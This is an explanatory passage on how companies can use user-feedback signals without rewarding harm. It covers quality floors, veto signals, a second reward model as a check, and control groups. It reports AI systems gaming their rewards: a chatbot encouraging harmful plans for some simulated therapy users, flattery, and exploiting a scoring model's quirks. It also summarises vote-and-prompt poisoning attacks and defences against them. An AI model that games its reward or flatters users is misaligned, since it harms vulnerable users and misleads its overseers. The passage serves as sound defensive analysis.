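An average can still hide serious harm to a few people, like the 2% of simulated therapy users whose plans a chatbot learned to encourage. A quality floor for each answer, or for each group of users, protects them better. But quality will tend to fall to the floor, because above it only engagement counts. An answer with a quality of 7 and an engagement of 5 would beat A. A floor also protects only what the quality measure captures, so flattery that the measure wrongly scores as good will pass.

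Companies also use floors when deciding whether to release a change. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a 21-day test in which a new source of recommendations raised streams outside users' habits by 5.4%, with no drop in overall engagement or user satisfaction. Kuaishou checks likes, follows, shares and comments before adopting a change that raises watch time. In its test of the length correction, shares fell by 0.86%. The fall was not statistically significant, but the margin of error was 1.2 points, so the true fall could have been about 2%. A rule that blocks only statistically significant drops is easiest to pass with a small test. A stricter rule would require the test to be large enough to rule out any drop bigger than an agreed size.

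### Using a signal without rewarding it

A company can learn from user behaviour without training on it, and the mildest way is to monitor it. If retries double after a release, the company should find out why, even though a retry has several possible causes.

A stronger use is a veto, which lets a signal block a release but never count in its favour. Raising the signal above the required level therefore brings no benefit. The protection weakens if a team keeps submitting new versions until one passes, because this selects for versions that pass, including those that pass by luck.

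User behaviour can also help annotators find failures. Suppose 5% of all answers are bad, but 20% of the answers that users retried or complained about are bad. Annotators who read the second group will find four times as many failures per hour, and they can work out what went wrong, which the retry alone doesn't show. They should also read some random answers. Customers in Kongsilp's simulated airline thanked the agent for bookings it had got wrong, and a search for complaints would have missed those errors.

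### Detecting failure

A company that includes a signal in the reward also needs a measure it does not train on, such as the score from a second reward model. Nie and colleagues train their chatbot on a model that scores each reply separately, but evaluate new versions with both that model and another that compares two replies and picks the better one. A chatbot that has only learned to exploit the scoring model's quirks should do less well with the second model. However, both models started from the same version of Llama and were trained on annotators' preferences, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. A model trained on different data would be a stronger check.

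Counting simple style features can reveal changes that the scores miss. Meta's chatbots drifted towards emojis and goodbyes, and a chart of either would have shown the drift within days. Counts can also help prevent such drift. Before training the preference model, Nie and colleagues filter reply pairs using limits on features such as differences in length and emoji count, so that the model can't use those features as signs of quality.

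Some changes are noticeable only across many outputs. *SMART* (2025) describes a piano-music generator trained with rewards from a model that predicts how people rate the sound of music. Average ratings rose in a preliminary study with 14 listeners, but training too hard on the reward sharply reduced the variety of the music. A listener who hears one piece can't tell that the next hundred sound like it, so the company has to measure variety separately.

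Long-running control groups, in which a random group of users keeps the old version for months, can catch slower damage. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in ranking on social media takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up steadily towards its limit, a week-long test like Meta's would show only about 15% of it, and an eventual loss of 2% would look like 0.3%. Short tests also include too few occasional users, who may not open the app that week. But keeping people on an old version is expensive, and teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run long are not typical.

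Delayed outcomes can reveal benefits as well as harm, as the second brief did in Microsoft's writing experiment. But they need the same scrutiny as immediate ones, because a recording's length can bias them just as it biases completion rates. *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (2026) uses the share of listeners who return to an audiobook within 14 days, and notes that this counts against short recordings, which people may finish in one sitting.

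### People who give false feedback on purpose

These corrections assume that users are honest, even if careless or polite. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single user with no special access can change a model for everyone using only prompts and votes. Such attacks inserted invented facts and false financial news into the model and made it write less secure code. Votes can therefore alter what a model presents as true, as well as its tone.

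Having many honest users gives only limited protection against false votes. A few false votes on an invented fact may be the only feedback on that subject, because hardly anyone else votes on it. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that as few as 100 planted training examples could cause systematic errors. In 2026, some of Kongsilp's shopping agents collapsed after even fewer bad examples, though nobody had planted them. Those agents were small models that learned from little data each night, so the result doesn't carry over to a large product.

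Companies can limit how much any one account contributes, and can check factual claims against other sources before training on them. They can also discard examples to which the model assigns a very low probability. The 2023 paper found that this removed many of the planted examples, but also a moderate number of good ones. However, one person can get around account limits by opening many accounts, and an improbable example may come from an honest user with unusual needs. Relying on passive signals would not help, because a program can play a clip to the end as easily as it can click a thumbs-up button. Requiring several unrelated accounts to agree makes an attack harder, but it also discards honest feedback on subjects that few people ask about.
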